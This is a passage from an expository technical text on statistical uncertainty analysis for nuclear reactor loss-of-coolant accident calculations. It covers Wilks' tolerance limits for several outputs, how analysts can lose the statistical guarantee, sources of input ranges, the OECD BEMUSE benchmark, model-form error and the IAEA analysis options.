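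Guba, Makai and Pál published a general solution in 2003. It gives the number of runs needed for the maxima of all the outputs to jointly cover 95 percent of possible accidents with 95 percent confidence, whatever the relation between the outputs. Each additional output adds as many runs as moving down one rank, so two outputs require 93 runs and three require 124.

In Shockling's data, the maxima from 59 runs bounded the 95th percentiles of PCT and oxidation separately about 95 percent of the time, but both together only 92.3 percent of the time. With 124 runs, the second-highest value of each output bounded both together 98.1 percent of the time. This exceeds the formula's guaranteed 95 percent because PCT and oxidation tend to rise together. The drawback is a higher PCT limit, which averaged 1906°F, compared with 1859°F for a 124-run analysis of PCT alone.

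Nutt and Wallis (2004), in *Evaluation of nuclear safety from the outputs of computer codes*, read the regulations differently. The rule sets a separate criterion for each output, so they asked for the probability that every maximum reaches the 95th percentile of its own output, without requiring the maxima to enclose 95 percent of accidents jointly. This probability depends on how closely the outputs are related. If two outputs always rise and fall together, 59 runs bound both percentiles with 95 percent confidence, as for a single output. If they are unrelated, the confidence is 0.9515², or about 90.5 percent. Shockling's 92.3 percent lies between these values.

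On this reading, 72 runs are enough for two outputs, however they are related. The chance that a given maximum is too low is 0.95⁷², or 2.49 percent, so the chance that at least one of the two is too low is at most 4.98 percent.

In *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, Pál and Makai (2005) proposed a sign test, which counts a run as a success only if every output is within its limit, so each run gives a single yes or no however many outputs it has. If all 59 runs succeed, the analyst can claim with 95 percent confidence that at least 95 percent of possible accidents would meet every limit.

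| What the analyst claims, with 95% confidence | Runs for two outputs | Runs for three outputs |
|---|---|---|
| The maxima jointly cover 95% of accidents | 93 | 124 |
| Each maximum reaches its own 95th percentile | 72 | 80 |
| At least 95% of accidents meet every regulatory limit, if no run violates one | 59 | 59 |

The numbers differ because they support different claims. Yuri Orechwa published a comment on the 2004 paper the following year, and Pál and Makai accused earlier writers of using the wrong formula for related outputs. Mendizábal Sanz notes that the US rule left it unclear whether the high probability applies to each criterion or to all of them together. He considers the joint requirement safer, because a plant that meets the criteria jointly at the 95 percent level also meets each one at that level, but a plant that meets each one at that level may not meet them jointly. If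 4 percent of breaks exceeded the temperature limit and a different 4 percent exceeded the oxidation limit, the plant would meet each criterion with 96 percent probability but both with only 92 percent.

The sign test fits a joint requirement best, since the regulator wants to know whether the plant would stay within all the limits. But it ignores how close each run comes to them, so a run that reaches 2199°F counts the same as one that reaches 1500°F. An owner who also wants to report the highest temperature and oxidation as values that jointly cover 95 percent of accidents needs the larger samples that Guba, Makai and Pál call for.

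Pál and Makai also recommended the sign test to address the poor repeatability of the maximum, but it does not solve that problem for a pass-or-fail decision. With one output and no permitted failures, the sign test and the 59-run maximum give the same result from the same runs, and a second set of runs can reverse that result.

### How analysts can lose the guarantee

The formula applies to one random sample and a procedure chosen in advance. An analyst who draws a new sample after a bad result and reports only the best one no longer has 95 percent confidence. Suppose 6 percent of possible results exceed the limit. One set of 59 runs would pass 2.6 percent of the time, but an analyst who tried ten sets would get at least one pass about 23 percent of the time. The analyst should pool all the runs and use the rank that suits the total number of runs.

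Choosing the rank after seeing the results has a similar effect. An analyst might do 59 runs, find one above the limit, and extend the sample to 93 because that permits one exceedance. For a plant with exactly 5 percent of results above the limit, either test alone would pass it no more than 5 percent of the time. Allowing the switch from the first to the second raises the chance of passing to about 7.5 percent, and allowing a further extension to 124 runs raises it to about 9.3 percent. An analyst who wants the option to extend the sample has to set stricter conditions at each stage.

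Code crashes are harder to handle, because large programs sometimes stop for numerical reasons that have nothing to do with how hot the core would get. Replacing crashed runs does no harm if crashes are unrelated to temperature. But a crash may be more likely when conditions change violently, and those may be the hottest cases. If the run that would have given the highest of 59 results crashes and the analyst leaves it out, the reported maximum is the second highest of the 59. The confidence that it reaches the 95th percentile is then only about 80 percent. A safer plan is to do 93 runs and, if one crashes, count it as the highest result and report the highest of the rest.

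Mendizábal Sanz stresses that the sample must be random. Engineers who choose a spread of representative cases by hand cannot use the formula, because those cases do not each have an independent 5 percent chance of landing above Q. More sophisticated sampling schemes can also break the independence assumption. Latin hypercube sampling, for example, divides each input's range into equally probable slices and uses each slice once. This spreads the runs evenly but makes them depend on one another, so 0.95ⁿ is no longer exact.

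Most of these problems are easier to prevent than to detect. Before the first calculation, an owner can record the number of runs, the rank, how crashes will be treated and the random seed. A reviewer can then reproduce the sample and check whether anything is missing.

### Alternatives that use more of the data

Wilks' method uses the temperatures only to rank the runs, then reports one of those temperatures as the limit. An analyst who assumes a normal distribution can instead use every result by calculating the limit from the sample mean and standard deviation. With 59 runs, this 95/95 limit is about 2.02 standard deviations above the sample mean, while the maximum, which Wilks' method reports, is on average 2.31 above it. For Shockling's PCT data, which have a standard deviation of 230°F, the difference is about 67°F.

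The saving depends on the assumption holding in the upper tail, where a sample of 59 contains only about three results above the true 95th percentile. Shockling found that neither PCT nor oxidation was normally distributed in his data. Assuming normality would have made little difference for PCT, since the mean plus 1.645 standard deviations is 1770°F, almost exactly the true 95th percentile. But one 59-run sample could not have shown that agreement, and nothing suggests that it would hold for oxidation.

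For a code at Idaho National Laboratory, Hallee and Metzroth compared Wilks' method with a parametric method, which assumes a particular shape for the distribution. The parametric method came within about 3 percent of the correct value but used 1,200 runs. Wilks' method, using the fourth highest result of 153 runs, overestimated that value by about 21 percent, measured in standard deviations above the mean. They recommended Wilks' method with 153 runs because they judged the extra conservatism acceptable for so much less computing.

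In *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems*, Pál and Makai (2002) used a Bayesian calculation that treats every possible success rate as equally likely before any runs. After n successful runs, the probability that the true rate is at least 95 percent is then 1 − 0.95ⁿ⁺¹, so the calculation requires one run fewer than Wilks' formula. They concluded that the choice among standard methods makes little difference to the number of runs.

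A newer Bayesian method is meant to give a tighter limit from the same data. Pourmohamad, Richardson and Sansó (2026), in *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals*, estimate the percentile with a lopsided penalty. For the 95th percentile, an estimate below a data point is penalized 19 times as heavily as one above it by the same distance, and the average penalty is smallest at the true percentile. The method turns these penalties into a range of plausible values for the percentile and takes a high value from that range as the limit. The analyst repeatedly resamples the data to adjust a tuning parameter, which controls the width of the range, until the limit succeeds at the intended rate.

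In simulations with 45 normally distributed data points, 95 percent coverage and 90 percent confidence, the average limit was 2.03 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.21 for Wilks' method. The average excess over the true 95th percentile was therefore about a third smaller, and both methods gave limits at or above that percentile about 90 percent of the time. For a distribution with a much heavier tail, the average limit fell from 12.9 with Wilks' method to 7.2, with similar reliability.

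Wilks' formula gives an exact guarantee for a finite sample, but the new method's proof applies only as the sample becomes very large. The usual tuning procedure can also fail to settle on a value, as it did with 15 highly skewed measurements of lead in air. Pourmohamad and colleagues instead searched for a value by trial and obtained a limit of 436 micrograms per cubic metre, compared with 1,000 from Wilks' method. They did not test the method on reactor calculations, and their one-sided simulations used 90 percent confidence instead of 95. An owner who expects a result near 2200°F would do better to plan on 181 runs from the start, which also tightens the limit and keeps the exact guarantee.

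## Where the input uncertainty ranges come from

Running a code more times locates the 95th percentile of its results more precisely, but cannot correct errors in the input ranges. KAERI, a South Korean research institute, did 3,500 random runs for L2-5, a large-break test at the LOFT reactor. As Kovtonyuk, Petruzzi and D'Auria (2011) report in *Error Sources Considered in the "UMAE Driven" CIAU Methodology*, the 95th percentile of the first temperature peak had almost settled at 1652°F after about 1,000 runs. A tolerance limit from 93 runs was 1735°F, or 83°F higher. But if KAERI had assumed too narrow a range for the heat transfer from rod to steam, all 3,500 runs would have drawn their values from that range.

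Glaeser (2010) notes in *Uncertainty Analysis Becoming Common Practice in Safety Assessment* that power increases have brought results closer to the licensing limits, so regulators examine how owners do the calculations more carefully. The input ranges most need their attention, because the statistical steps that follow are routine.

### Factory data, experiments and judgement

Manufacturing data give the most easily justified ranges, since a fuel maker knows the tolerances of its pellets and tubes. Zhu and Mullin, in *Fuel Performance Outputs Using ELESTRES Code Assessed Through GRS Uncertainty Method*, varied such data together to find the spread in fuel temperature and gas pressure for safety analyses in New Brunswick. They still had to choose subjective distributions, because a tolerance gives the endpoints of a range but not how often real values lie near them.

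Uncertainty ranges are harder to set for the heat transfer and flow formulas. Kovtonyuk (2014), in *Development of Methodology for Evaluation of Uncertainties of System Thermal-Hydraulic Codes' Input*, ranks four ways to do it. The best is to simulate experiments with the same code that will analyse the plant. The second is to use experimental data without the code, the third is to use published values, and the last is to rely on expert judgement.

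The code matters because developers often change a published formula when they build it into the code, for example to remove a sudden jump or to extend it beyond the tested conditions, so the scatter of the data around the published formula doesn't measure the code's error. Experimenters also derive these formulas from steady flow, which hardly any part of a plant has during a LOCA. Kovtonyuk says that experiments supply only a few of the ranges and that analysts take most of them from judgement.

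The width of a range usually matters more than the shape of the distribution. Suppose an expert gives a heat-transfer rate a range of ±20 percent. If all values in the range are equally likely, the 95th percentile is 18 percent above the middle. If the distribution is normal and the endpoints are two standard deviations out, the 95th percentile is 16.4 percent above the middle. If the expert is overconfident and gives a range of ±10 percent instead, both numbers are halved.

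### Inverse quantification

A code needs some quantities that nobody can measure directly, such as the friction between steam and water. In inverse quantification, the analyst works backwards from a measurement, usually of temperature, to the parameter values that would make the code match it.

Suppose a code predicts 1640°F in a test and the thermocouple reads 1600°F. If 10 percent more heat transfer lowers the prediction by 20°F, then 20 percent more would make it match the measurement. The analyst repeats this for every measurement and gets a set of corrections, perhaps from −10 to +30 percent. Their mean and spread describe the uncertainty of the heat transfer formula.

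This simple method works only if one process dominates the test. In reflood, heat transfer and friction both affect the temperature, so a change in either could explain the missing 40°F. CIRCÉ, a method from the French atomic energy commission (CEA), separates them by using many measurements that respond differently to each parameter. It assumes that for every measurement

measured − calculated ≈ Σ sᵢ(aᵢ − aᵢ⁰) + measurement error

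Here aᵢ is the parameter value that would suit the test, aᵢ⁰ is the value in the code, and sᵢ is the change in the calculated result per unit change in that parameter. CIRCÉ searches for the means and standard deviations of the parameters that make the whole set of differences most likely.

The equation is a linear approximation, and CIRCÉ assumes that the parameters or their logarithms are normally distributed, so the user has to check both assumptions. The user also chooses by judgement which formulas to adjust. If the error comes from somewhere else in the code, the calculation will still attribute it to the chosen formulas.

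Kovtonyuk's own method, IPREM, needs only a few experiments. It compares whole temperature curves and finds how far a parameter can change before the agreement becomes unacceptable. Kovtonyuk derived ranges for two codes from a reflood test at the FEBA facility, then used them to predict tests at FEBA, PERICLES and ACHILLES. Most of the resulting bands covered the measured PCT, which is encouraging because no data from PERICLES or ACHILLES were used to set the ranges. But IPREM uses engineering criteria rather than statistics and gives no distribution within the range, so an analyst still has to assume one to calculate a 95/95 limit.

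### Sampling inputs or extrapolating errors

Most industrial analyses are based on the method of the German company GRS. Experts list every input they consider uncertain, give each a range and a distribution, and note which inputs depend on one another. GRS calls these distributions subjective because they mostly describe what the experts don't know, rather than how a quantity varies at random. The analyst then does about 100 runs, sampling all the inputs together for each one. Wilks' formula gives the minimum number of runs.

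The same runs show which inputs had the most influence, so experts need not rank them in advance as they do in CSAU. They still have to decide which inputs to include, and the analysis cannot rank any they leave out. As a check, GRS analysts first apply the method to an integral test of the same type of accident. If the calculated band does not contain the measurements, they revise the inputs before analyzing the plant.

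At the University of Pisa, Francesco D'Auria and colleagues avoid input ranges altogether. Their Uncertainty Method based on Accuracy Extrapolation (UMAE) compares a code's results with integral tests in facilities of different sizes and extrapolates the observed errors to the plant. A large disagreement in the tests gives a wide uncertainty band for the plant, whatever caused the disagreement. The analyst has to model the plant by the same rules as the facilities. The analyst also has to show that the plant calculation contains the same phenomena as the tests and that the code's accuracy does not change with size. The last condition is hard to meet. For example, TRAC's error for ECCS bypass changed direction at full scale.

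UMAE takes a lot of work, so the Pisa group stored the errors found with it in a database and built the Code with capability of Internal Assessment of Uncertainty (CIAU). CIAU describes the state of a plant by six quantities, including the pressure, the amount of water left in the cooling circuit and the cladding temperature. It divides each quantity into three to nine intervals, which gives 8,100 possible states. The user runs the plant calculation once, and for each moment the program looks up the errors recorded for the plant's state. It treats errors in a value, such as a temperature, separately from errors in timing.

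Brazil's regulator used CIAU as an independent check when it licensed the Angra-2 plant. CIAU's limits were within 20 K (36°F) of those from the applicant's method, and the regulator accepted the applicant's figures. Two methods that share so few assumptions are unlikely to agree by chance, so their agreement is better evidence than a second set of random runs would have been.

CIAU has had few other industrial users. It needs relevant experiments and cannot identify which part of the code caused an error. Kovtonyuk and colleagues concede that no fundamental principle governs how it combines errors from different facilities. As of 2011, only Pisa had the database, and it covered only two codes.

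### BEMUSE

Between 2004 and 2010, the OECD ran an exercise called BEMUSE to see whether different teams would find the same uncertainty for the same accident. Glaeser, D'Auria and colleagues (2011) summarize it in *Main Results of the OECD Best Estimate Methods, Uncertainty and Sensitivity Evaluation*. Fourteen teams from ten countries took part, using six codes. The Pisa team used CIAU, and the others sampled inputs and applied Wilks' formula.

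The teams began with the LOFT L2-5 test, whose results they already knew. Each team chose its own uncertain inputs and reported a band between a lower and an upper tolerance limit, each with 95 percent confidence. The overview compares ten bands.

| | First temperature peak | Second temperature peak |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowest band | 248°F (138 K) | 229°F (127 K) |
| Widest band | 848°F (471 K) | 1078°F (599 K) |
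| Largest difference between upper limits | 270°F (150 K) | 360°F (200 K) |
| Bands that missed the measured value | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

At the first peak, a Spanish team's uncertainty band lay entirely above the measured temperature, which is harmless for safety. At the second peak, a Swiss team's upper limit was below the measured temperature. An error in this direction is dangerous, and the team made it even though it could look up the measured value. Its central calculation was too low, and the team had allowed extremely little uncertainty above that calculation.

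Chance explains some of the spread. When KAERI's runs were grouped into 58 samples of 59 runs each, the highest result in a sample ranged from about 1646 to 1988°F, even though the inputs and code were the same. Chance alone could therefore produce much of the 270°F difference between upper limits, but it could not plausibly make one band more than three times as wide as another.

The second case was a complete cold-leg break at Zion, a four-loop Westinghouse plant in Illinois. Reventos, Glaeser and colleagues (2011) describe this stage in *Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analysis for a Nuclear Power Plant*. Because Zion had closed in 1998 and nobody could supply more details, the organizers gave the teams a common list of 20 uncertain inputs with ranges, such as ±8 percent for the power after shutdown and ±20 percent for the gap between pellet and cladding. They also fixed how the containment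 pressure and the pump speeds would change over time.

The teams that sampled inputs also did more runs for Zion than for LOFT. They used 59 to 150 runs and 13 to 64 uncertain inputs for LOFT, and 93 to 300 runs and 17 to 55 uncertain inputs for Zion.

Even so, the best estimates of PCT ranged from 1673°F (1185 K) to 1927°F (1326 K). All 14 bands overlapped only between 1738 and 1769°F, a range of 31°F (17 K). The lowest upper limit was therefore 1769°F, which was 158°F below the highest best estimate. The team that set this limit was claiming, with 95 percent confidence, that at least 95 percent of possible results lay below it.

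Three teams varied only the inputs on the common list and left out uncertainty in the code's physical models. This made their bands too narrow, which explains part of the poor overlap. Most of the rest came from differences between the teams' best estimates, which more runs would not have reduced.

Glaeser and colleagues still considered the methods mature enough for licensing. They thought it acceptable for people with different experience to get different bands, and pointed out that conservative calculations also vary between analysts. This defence has some merit, since the exercise had no equivalent of the 139 questions that the NRC asked Framatome, and a plant owner knows far more about its own reactor than these teams knew about Zion. But a mature statistical method is not enough if its inputs are this open to dispute. A regulator normally sees one analysis from one team, and cannot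 tell from its tolerance limit that another competent team would have put the limit 200°F higher.

### The user effect

The user effect is the difference in results when competent analysts apply the same code to the same problem. Kovtonyuk and colleagues think it may be the largest source of uncertainty in these calculations.

Much of it comes from how analysts divide the plant into cells. Some of the Zion teams modelled the reactor vessel in three dimensions, while others used parallel one-dimensional channels, with or without connections that let water cross between them. These choices change how much emergency water reaches the core in the calculation. Analysts also choose among a code's options, such as whether to switch on a special reflood model, and fill gaps in the plant data with their own estimates. The organizers had recommended cell layouts and options, and Reventos and colleagues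 report that the spread depended strongly on how closely each team followed them.

The results also depend on the code. Three teams used the French code CATHARE for Zion and four used the American code RELAP5. Results were fairly consistent within each group but differed between the groups for the final quench. The same code with the same input can also give different results on two computers. The difference is usually small, but it is noticeable if the course of the accident depends on whether a threshold is crossed.

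Uncertainty analysis adds further choices, including the range for each input. One South Korean team attributed its very low lower limit for the first LOFT peak to a single input, the maximum conductance of the gap between pellet and cladding, which it had set too high. Other teams made the ranges for important inputs too narrow because they relied on judgement and had too little experience testing the code against experiments.

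Some teams also mishandled crashed runs. If the four hottest of 100 runs crash and the analyst reports the second highest value from the other 96, that value is the sixth highest of all 100. The sixth highest value reaches the 95th percentile with only about 38 percent confidence.

Appendix K removes some of these choices, such as the range for decay heat, but the analyst still designs the cells and interprets the plant data, so two Appendix K results for one plant can also differ. Unlike an Appendix K analysis, a realistic analysis is presented as having quantified its uncertainty, even though the usual calculation leaves out the part that comes from the analyst.

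### PREMIUM and SAPIUM

BEMUSE ended by recommending international work on how to derive the uncertainty of a code's physical models from experiments. The OECD's next project, PREMIUM, did this work for reflood. Teams used methods such as CIRCÉ and IPREM to derive input ranges from FEBA tests, then predicted PERICLES tests without seeing the measurements. Their ranges again differed widely, and their uncertainty bands fitted PERICLES less well than FEBA. The user effect remained even though a calculation had replaced expert judgement, because teams still chose different parameters, measurements and criteria for a good fit.

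The teams had no agreed procedure for making those choices, so a further project, SAPIUM, wrote guidance for one. Under this guidance, an analyst first defines the problem, assesses whether the available experiments represent the plant, and checks that the code can simulate them. The analyst then derives the input ranges and tests them against experiments that were not used to derive them. This last step is the most valuable, because a range that is too narrow can look adequate on the data used to derive it.

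## Errors that sampling the inputs does not reveal

Even perfect input ranges do not account for model-form uncertainty, which is error from wrong or missing equations rather than from uncertain parameter values. Every random run uses the same equations, so a mistake in them shifts all the results, and the spread of the results does not reveal it.

In this invented example, a code calculates an average peak cladding temperature of 1500°F for a large break, and the uncertain inputs make the results vary normally with a standard deviation of 100°F. The limit of 2200°F is seven standard deviations above the average, so all 59 runs with sampled inputs will almost certainly pass. But the code does not model how swollen cladding blocks the flow of steam, which adds 800°F in the real plant. The real temperatures average 2300°F, and 84 percent of large breaks exceed the limit.

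| Runs | Average 95/95 limit | True 95th percentile | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59, highest result | 1731°F | 2464°F | 733°F |
| 181, fifth highest result | 1695°F | 2464°F | 769°F |
| Unlimited | 1664°F | 2464°F | 800°F |

Extra runs make the answer slightly worse, because they remove the excess that Wilks' formula adds when the sample is small. A sensitivity study would not help either, because the blockage is not one of the inputs. Wider input ranges would cover the blockage only if varying one of the inputs could produce the same effect.

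### Where the errors come from

A reactor code applies the conservation of mass, momentum and energy to each cell of the modelled plant. These laws do not determine how strongly steam drags on water or how fast a fuel rod loses heat, so developers add closure equations, which they usually fit to experiments. *Bayesian inference and non-linear extensions of the CIRCE method* (Damblin and Gaillard, 2019) calls quantifying the uncertainty of these equations a critical prerequisite for BEPU. An analyst can multiply a closure equation by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2 to allow for scatter in the data. But if real heat transfer falls in conditions where the equation makes it rise, no factor in that range will correct the trend.

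A code can also lack a phenomenon, or the analysts can leave it out because they think it unimportant. Pourgol-Mohammad, Mosleh and Modarres (2007), in *Integrated Methodology for Thermal-Hydraulics Code Uncertainty Analysis*, note that CSAU and similar methods cut the list of phenomena from around 50 to five or six. They warn that the discarded phenomena could together matter almost as much as the remaining ones if each contributes 2 to 5 percent of the total uncertainty.

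That is true if the discarded effects all shift the result in the same direction. If they are independent, they partly cancel. Forty-five independent effects, each with a standard deviation 5 percent of that of the retained effects together, have a combined standard deviation of about 34 percent and widen the total by only about 5 percent. A single large effect that the experts wrongly judged to be small is a greater danger.

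Coarse meshes cause another kind of error, because each cell has only one average pressure and velocity. Averaging hides any hot spot smaller than a cell. *An Integrated Approach for Characterization of Uncertainty* (Pourgol-Mohamad, Modarres and Mosleh, 2013) gives the example of flow through a break, where the cells are too large for the momentum equation to produce a satisfactory velocity. The code uses the result of a separate model instead.

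A coding error affects every run, as TRAC's misapplied heat-transfer formula did until someone noticed it. The analysis can also cover the wrong accident. Simulating a large pipe break any number of times would have given no warning of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where a relief valve stuck open and the operators, misled by a high water-level reading, cut back the emergency cooling.

### From a small facility to a full-size plant

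Engineers have to extrapolate from small experiments, so they have spent decades studying the errors this causes. A test facility with the full height of a plant but one-hundredth of its volume has one-hundredth of the cross-section, so its pipes are a tenth as wide. Each litre of water then touches ten times as much metal, so the walls release too much heat into the water. The narrow vessel also suppresses sideways flow. Engineers can reduce the height instead, but this distorts gravity-driven flows.

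*OECD/NEA/CSNI state-of-the-art report on scaling in system thermal-hydraulics applications* (Mascari, D'Auria and colleagues, 2023) treats scaling distortions in test facilities as inevitable. Designers reproduce the processes they think dominant and accept distortion in the rest. There is no generally accepted criterion for how much distortion is tolerable, and the available measures do not show how much a distortion changes peak cladding temperature (PCT).

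In scaling analysis, engineers look for distortions before they build anything by comparing dimensionless ratios, such as the ratio of a flow's inertia to gravity, between the facility and the plant. But they derive many of these ratios from equations with the same doubtful closure terms as the codes, which Mascari and colleagues call a paradox. If a phenomenon is missing from the equations, no ratio will represent it.

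Counterpart tests provide more independent evidence. Experimenters repeat the same accident in facilities of different sizes, matching the pressure, the break, the emergency injection and the timing of operators' actions. If the results agree, they are less likely to come from the peculiarities of one facility. But Mascari and colleagues say that nothing guarantees the results will hold at sizes beyond the largest facility tested. In the ECCS bypass tests, the flow pattern changed at larger sizes in ways that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from smaller ones.

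They also report that the codes' accuracy may not depend on the size of the experiment. This is reassuring for phenomena that experimenters have tested over a wide range of sizes, but it is weak evidence for others, because TRAC's error for bypass changed direction at full scale.

### Correcting the model

An analyst who knows about a fault can bound its effect and add the bound to the result, as the CSAU group did with its biases, but this does not cover faults that nobody has found. Pourgol-Mohamad (2010), in *Thermal Hydraulics Structural Uncertainty Analysis*, asks why an expert who can describe a model's error does not simply correct the model. One answer is that bounding an error requires less knowledge than correcting it. The analyst may be able to show that a fault changes the result by at most 100°F without knowing the right equation.

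Analysts can also correct a bias in the wrong direction. The same paper gives TRAC's model of choked flow an average bias of 1.2, defined as measured flow divided by calculated flow, and describes this as a 20 percent overprediction. By that definition, the calculated flow was about 17 percent too low. An analyst who divided it by 1.2 to correct the supposed overprediction would leave it about 31 percent too low.

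A discrepancy term represents the model's error without attributing it to a particular fault. A common form is

measured(x) = code(x, θ) + δ(x) + measurement error

Here x describes the conditions of the test, θ stands for the code's uncertain parameters, and δ is the discrepancy, which the analyst estimates by comparing the code's predictions with experiments. If the code in the invented example predicted 1500°F for a test that reached 2300°F, δ would be 800°F under those conditions, and the analyst could estimate it without knowing about the blocked steam path.

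Analysts often cannot separate δ from θ using the data, because a wrong parameter and a missing equation can produce the same difference between prediction and measurement. Extrapolation is a more serious problem. Suppose the code's predicted temperatures are 20, 40 and 60°F too low in facilities one-tenth, two-tenths and three-tenths the size of the plant. A straight line through these errors gives an error of 200°F at full size, but if the flow pattern changes at half size, the line no longer applies beyond that point. The analyst can widen the uncertainty of δ outside the tested range, but cannot determine from the data how much to widen it.

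Comparing competing models reveals some of the uncertainty about which equation is right. The GRS method, for example, has been used to sample among three models of critical heat flux, weighted by credibility. Some codes also let the user blend two formulas. To calculate how much water can fall against rising steam, RELAP5 has one formula for small diameters and another for large ones, and the user sets the mixture with a number between 0 and 1. The spread between models is informative if their developers made different mistakes, but models that all omit the same phenomenon can agree closely and still be wrong.

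### IMTHUA

The most systematic of these remedies is the Integrated Methodology for Thermal-Hydraulics Uncertainty Analysis (IMTHUA), which researchers at the University of Maryland developed for the NRC. In the first phase, experts rank phenomena by how much they influence the accident and how uncertain they are. The analyst then samples the parameters, along with correction factors and alternative equations inside the code. In the second phase, the analyst corrects the calculated temperatures with integral tests that were not used to set the inputs.

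If every test has a matching calculation, the error is simply the measured value minus the calculated one. Usually there is no such match, because the starting conditions differ. The Maryland group therefore fits one normal distribution to the code's results and another to the test results, and shifts and stretches the first to fit the second:

corrected PCT = m_test + (s_test / s_code) × (calculated PCT − m_code)

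Here m is a mean and s is a standard deviation. The formula assumes a perfect correlation between the calculations and the tests, which unmatched data cannot confirm. In a demonstration on LOFT, Pourgol-Mohammad and colleagues corrected 59 runs with three test results. They chose these from more than 20 tests because their conditions were closest. The correction moved the distribution slightly towards the measurements and widened it.

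The second phase can catch the effect of a missing equation, a coarse mesh or a coding error, because the tests include the real physics even if the code doesn't. Pourgol-Mohamad and colleagues claim only that it accounts for such errors "at least partially". That limited claim is fair, because three tests give a poor estimate of a standard deviation. Also, to apply results from a small facility to a power plant, experts must rate each test's relevance from 0 to 1, based on features such as the facility's size and the location of the break. The correction for unknown errors therefore relies on judgement where there is the least evidence, and it can't include a phenomenon that no facility has reproduced.

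### Protection that does not rely on one code

A regulator can repeat an owner's analysis with a different code and different staff. This is a good way to find coding errors and mistakes in the plant data, because two teams are unlikely to make the same ones. It is less useful for finding errors that the whole field shares. Pourgol-Mohamad notes, for instance, that TRAC and RELAP5 use the same blended formula for water falling against steam. Developers also test different codes against many of the same experiments, so two codes can agree because both fit the same incomplete data.

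Defence in depth can protect the public even if every code is wrong. Engineers build in several barriers so that the failure of one need not release radioactive material. At Three Mile Island about half the core melted, but the containment building held most of the radioactive material. The protection is weaker when one event defeats several barriers. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the tsunami knocked out most of the emergency power, and several cooling systems failed with it. Defence in depth is the only remedy here that can help with an accident nobody listed, but it gives no estimate of how wrong the calculation is.

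### Random variation and code error

Some uncertainty, called aleatory, comes from variation in the plant from one accident to the next, such as in the reactor's power at the moment of the break. Error in the code is epistemic, which means it comes from lack of knowledge. If an equation overstates cooling, it does so every time the same accident happens. The usual BEPU analysis samples both kinds of uncertainty together in each run, so the resulting percentile does not separate them.

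Suppose plant variation gives peak cladding temperature a standard deviation of 100°F, and the code has a fixed but unknown error, also with a standard deviation of 100°F. The combined standard deviation is 141°F, which puts the 95th percentile 233°F above the mean. The next accident has a 95 percent chance of staying below that temperature, but the analyst can be only about 75 percent confident that 95 percent of accidents would. To be 95 percent confident of covering 95 percent of accidents, the analyst must add 164.5°F for the variation and 164.5°F for the error, for a total of 329°F above the mean.

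With 59 runs, the average Wilks limit would be 327°F above the mean, which happens to be almost enough. With more runs, it would fall towards 233°F above the mean. The 95 percent confidence in Wilks' formula accounts for random variation in the sample, but not for a code error that is the same in every accident.

Sermer, Weaver and colleagues (2008), in *Using Statistical Inference for Decision Making in Best Estimate Analyses*, make a related argument about extreme values. They worked on Canadian CANDU reactors, where the fuel sits in hundreds of separate channels and the analyst needs the highest channel power. Suppose 100 channels have the same true power and each calculated value has an independent random error. The highest calculated value will be about 2.5 standard deviations too high on average, because choosing the highest value also chooses the largest error.

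Let ε be the calculated maximum minus the true one, and suppose that its 5th percentile is −10 kilowatts and its 95th is +40. Since the true value is the calculated value minus ε, the right 95 percent upper limit is 10 kilowatts above the calculated value. The usual method adds simulated errors to the calculated value and takes the 95th percentile, which is 40 kilowatts above it. In general,

usual limit − correct limit = ε₉₅ + ε₅

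and here the difference is 40 − 10 = 30 kilowatts. Sermer and colleagues conclude that the usual limits are too conservative for problems of this kind. But the formula works in both directions. If the errors ran from −40 to +10 kilowatts, the usual limit would be 30 kilowatts too low.

Sermer and colleagues keep variation and error separate by sampling real states from the reactor's operating history and calculating an error distribution for each one. This is better than inventing a distribution of plant states. However, the derivation assumes that the code represents the physics well, so it gives more accurate limits for known errors but cannot reveal an equation missing from the code.

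### Can surplus margin cover unknown errors?

One argument for conservative assumptions is that they also protect against errors nobody has found. They can do this only by restricting the plant. For example, multiplying decay heat by 1.2 in a calculation may force the owner to run the core at a lower peak power, which leaves a real margin for errors elsewhere.

A conservative model's surplus can cover an error unrelated to the assumptions that produced the surplus. Suppose a conservative model gives 2000°F where the analyst's best understanding of the accident gives 1400°F, and the 600°F surplus comes from assumptions about decay heat and ECCS bypass. If an omitted phenomenon adds 300°F, the true temperature is 1700°F, which is still below 2000°F. The surplus covers the omission here because the omitted phenomenon adds a limited amount of heat and leaves the accident otherwise the same.

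A fixed temperature surplus may not cover an omission that changes the course of the accident. Suppose the cladding heats up by 10°F per second until water reaches it, and an omitted blockage delays the water. A delay of 30 seconds adds 300°F, which the surplus covers, and a delay of 60 seconds adds 600°F, which uses all of it. If the blockage keeps the water out, the temperature keeps rising, and the cladding's reaction with steam makes it rise faster, so no fixed surplus is enough. Later research on highly irradiated fuel found that pellets can break up and move, which changes where the heat is produced.

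Conservative assumptions can also make such an omission harder to notice. If they cause the highest calculated temperature to occur during reflood, an analyst has little reason to look for a phenomenon missing from the model of blowdown.

A realistic analysis is better for finding omissions, because a disagreement with an experiment means that something is wrong, whereas a conservative model is supposed to disagree. But if the owner then raises the power until the 95/95 limit reaches 2200°F, little margin remains for the omissions that nobody found. Some margin is therefore worth keeping, and past mistakes give a rough idea of how much. The two largest biases in the CSAU demonstration came to 266°F, in a code that its developers had already tested extensively, so a calculated margin of 50°F would be poor protection against another such bias.

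## Options between fully conservative and fully realistic analysis

An analyst can keep some margin without making every assumption pessimistic, for example by using a realistic code while assuming that a pump has failed. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which publishes international nuclear safety standards, sorts such combinations into four options in the current edition of its guide SSG-2, *Deterministic Safety Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (2019). The guide classifies an analysis by its code, the safety systems assumed to work, and its initial and boundary conditions. Initial conditions are the state of the plant when the accident starts, and boundary conditions are the influences on it afterwards, such as containment pressure. The last column of the table gives the claim that follows from each combination.

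| Option | Computer code | Initial and boundary conditions | Availability of safety systems | What the analyst can claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | Conservative | Conservative | Conservative | The real accident should be less severe, with no stated probability |
| Combined | Realistic | Conservative | Conservative | The same, if the pessimistic conditions outweigh the code's errors |
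| Best estimate plus uncertainty | Realistic | Realistic with quantified uncertainty, some at their most unfavourable values | Conservative | The result stays within the limit with a stated probability, given the assumed failures |
| Realistic | Realistic | Realistic | Realistic | This is the expected course of the accident, with no bound on how much worse it could be |

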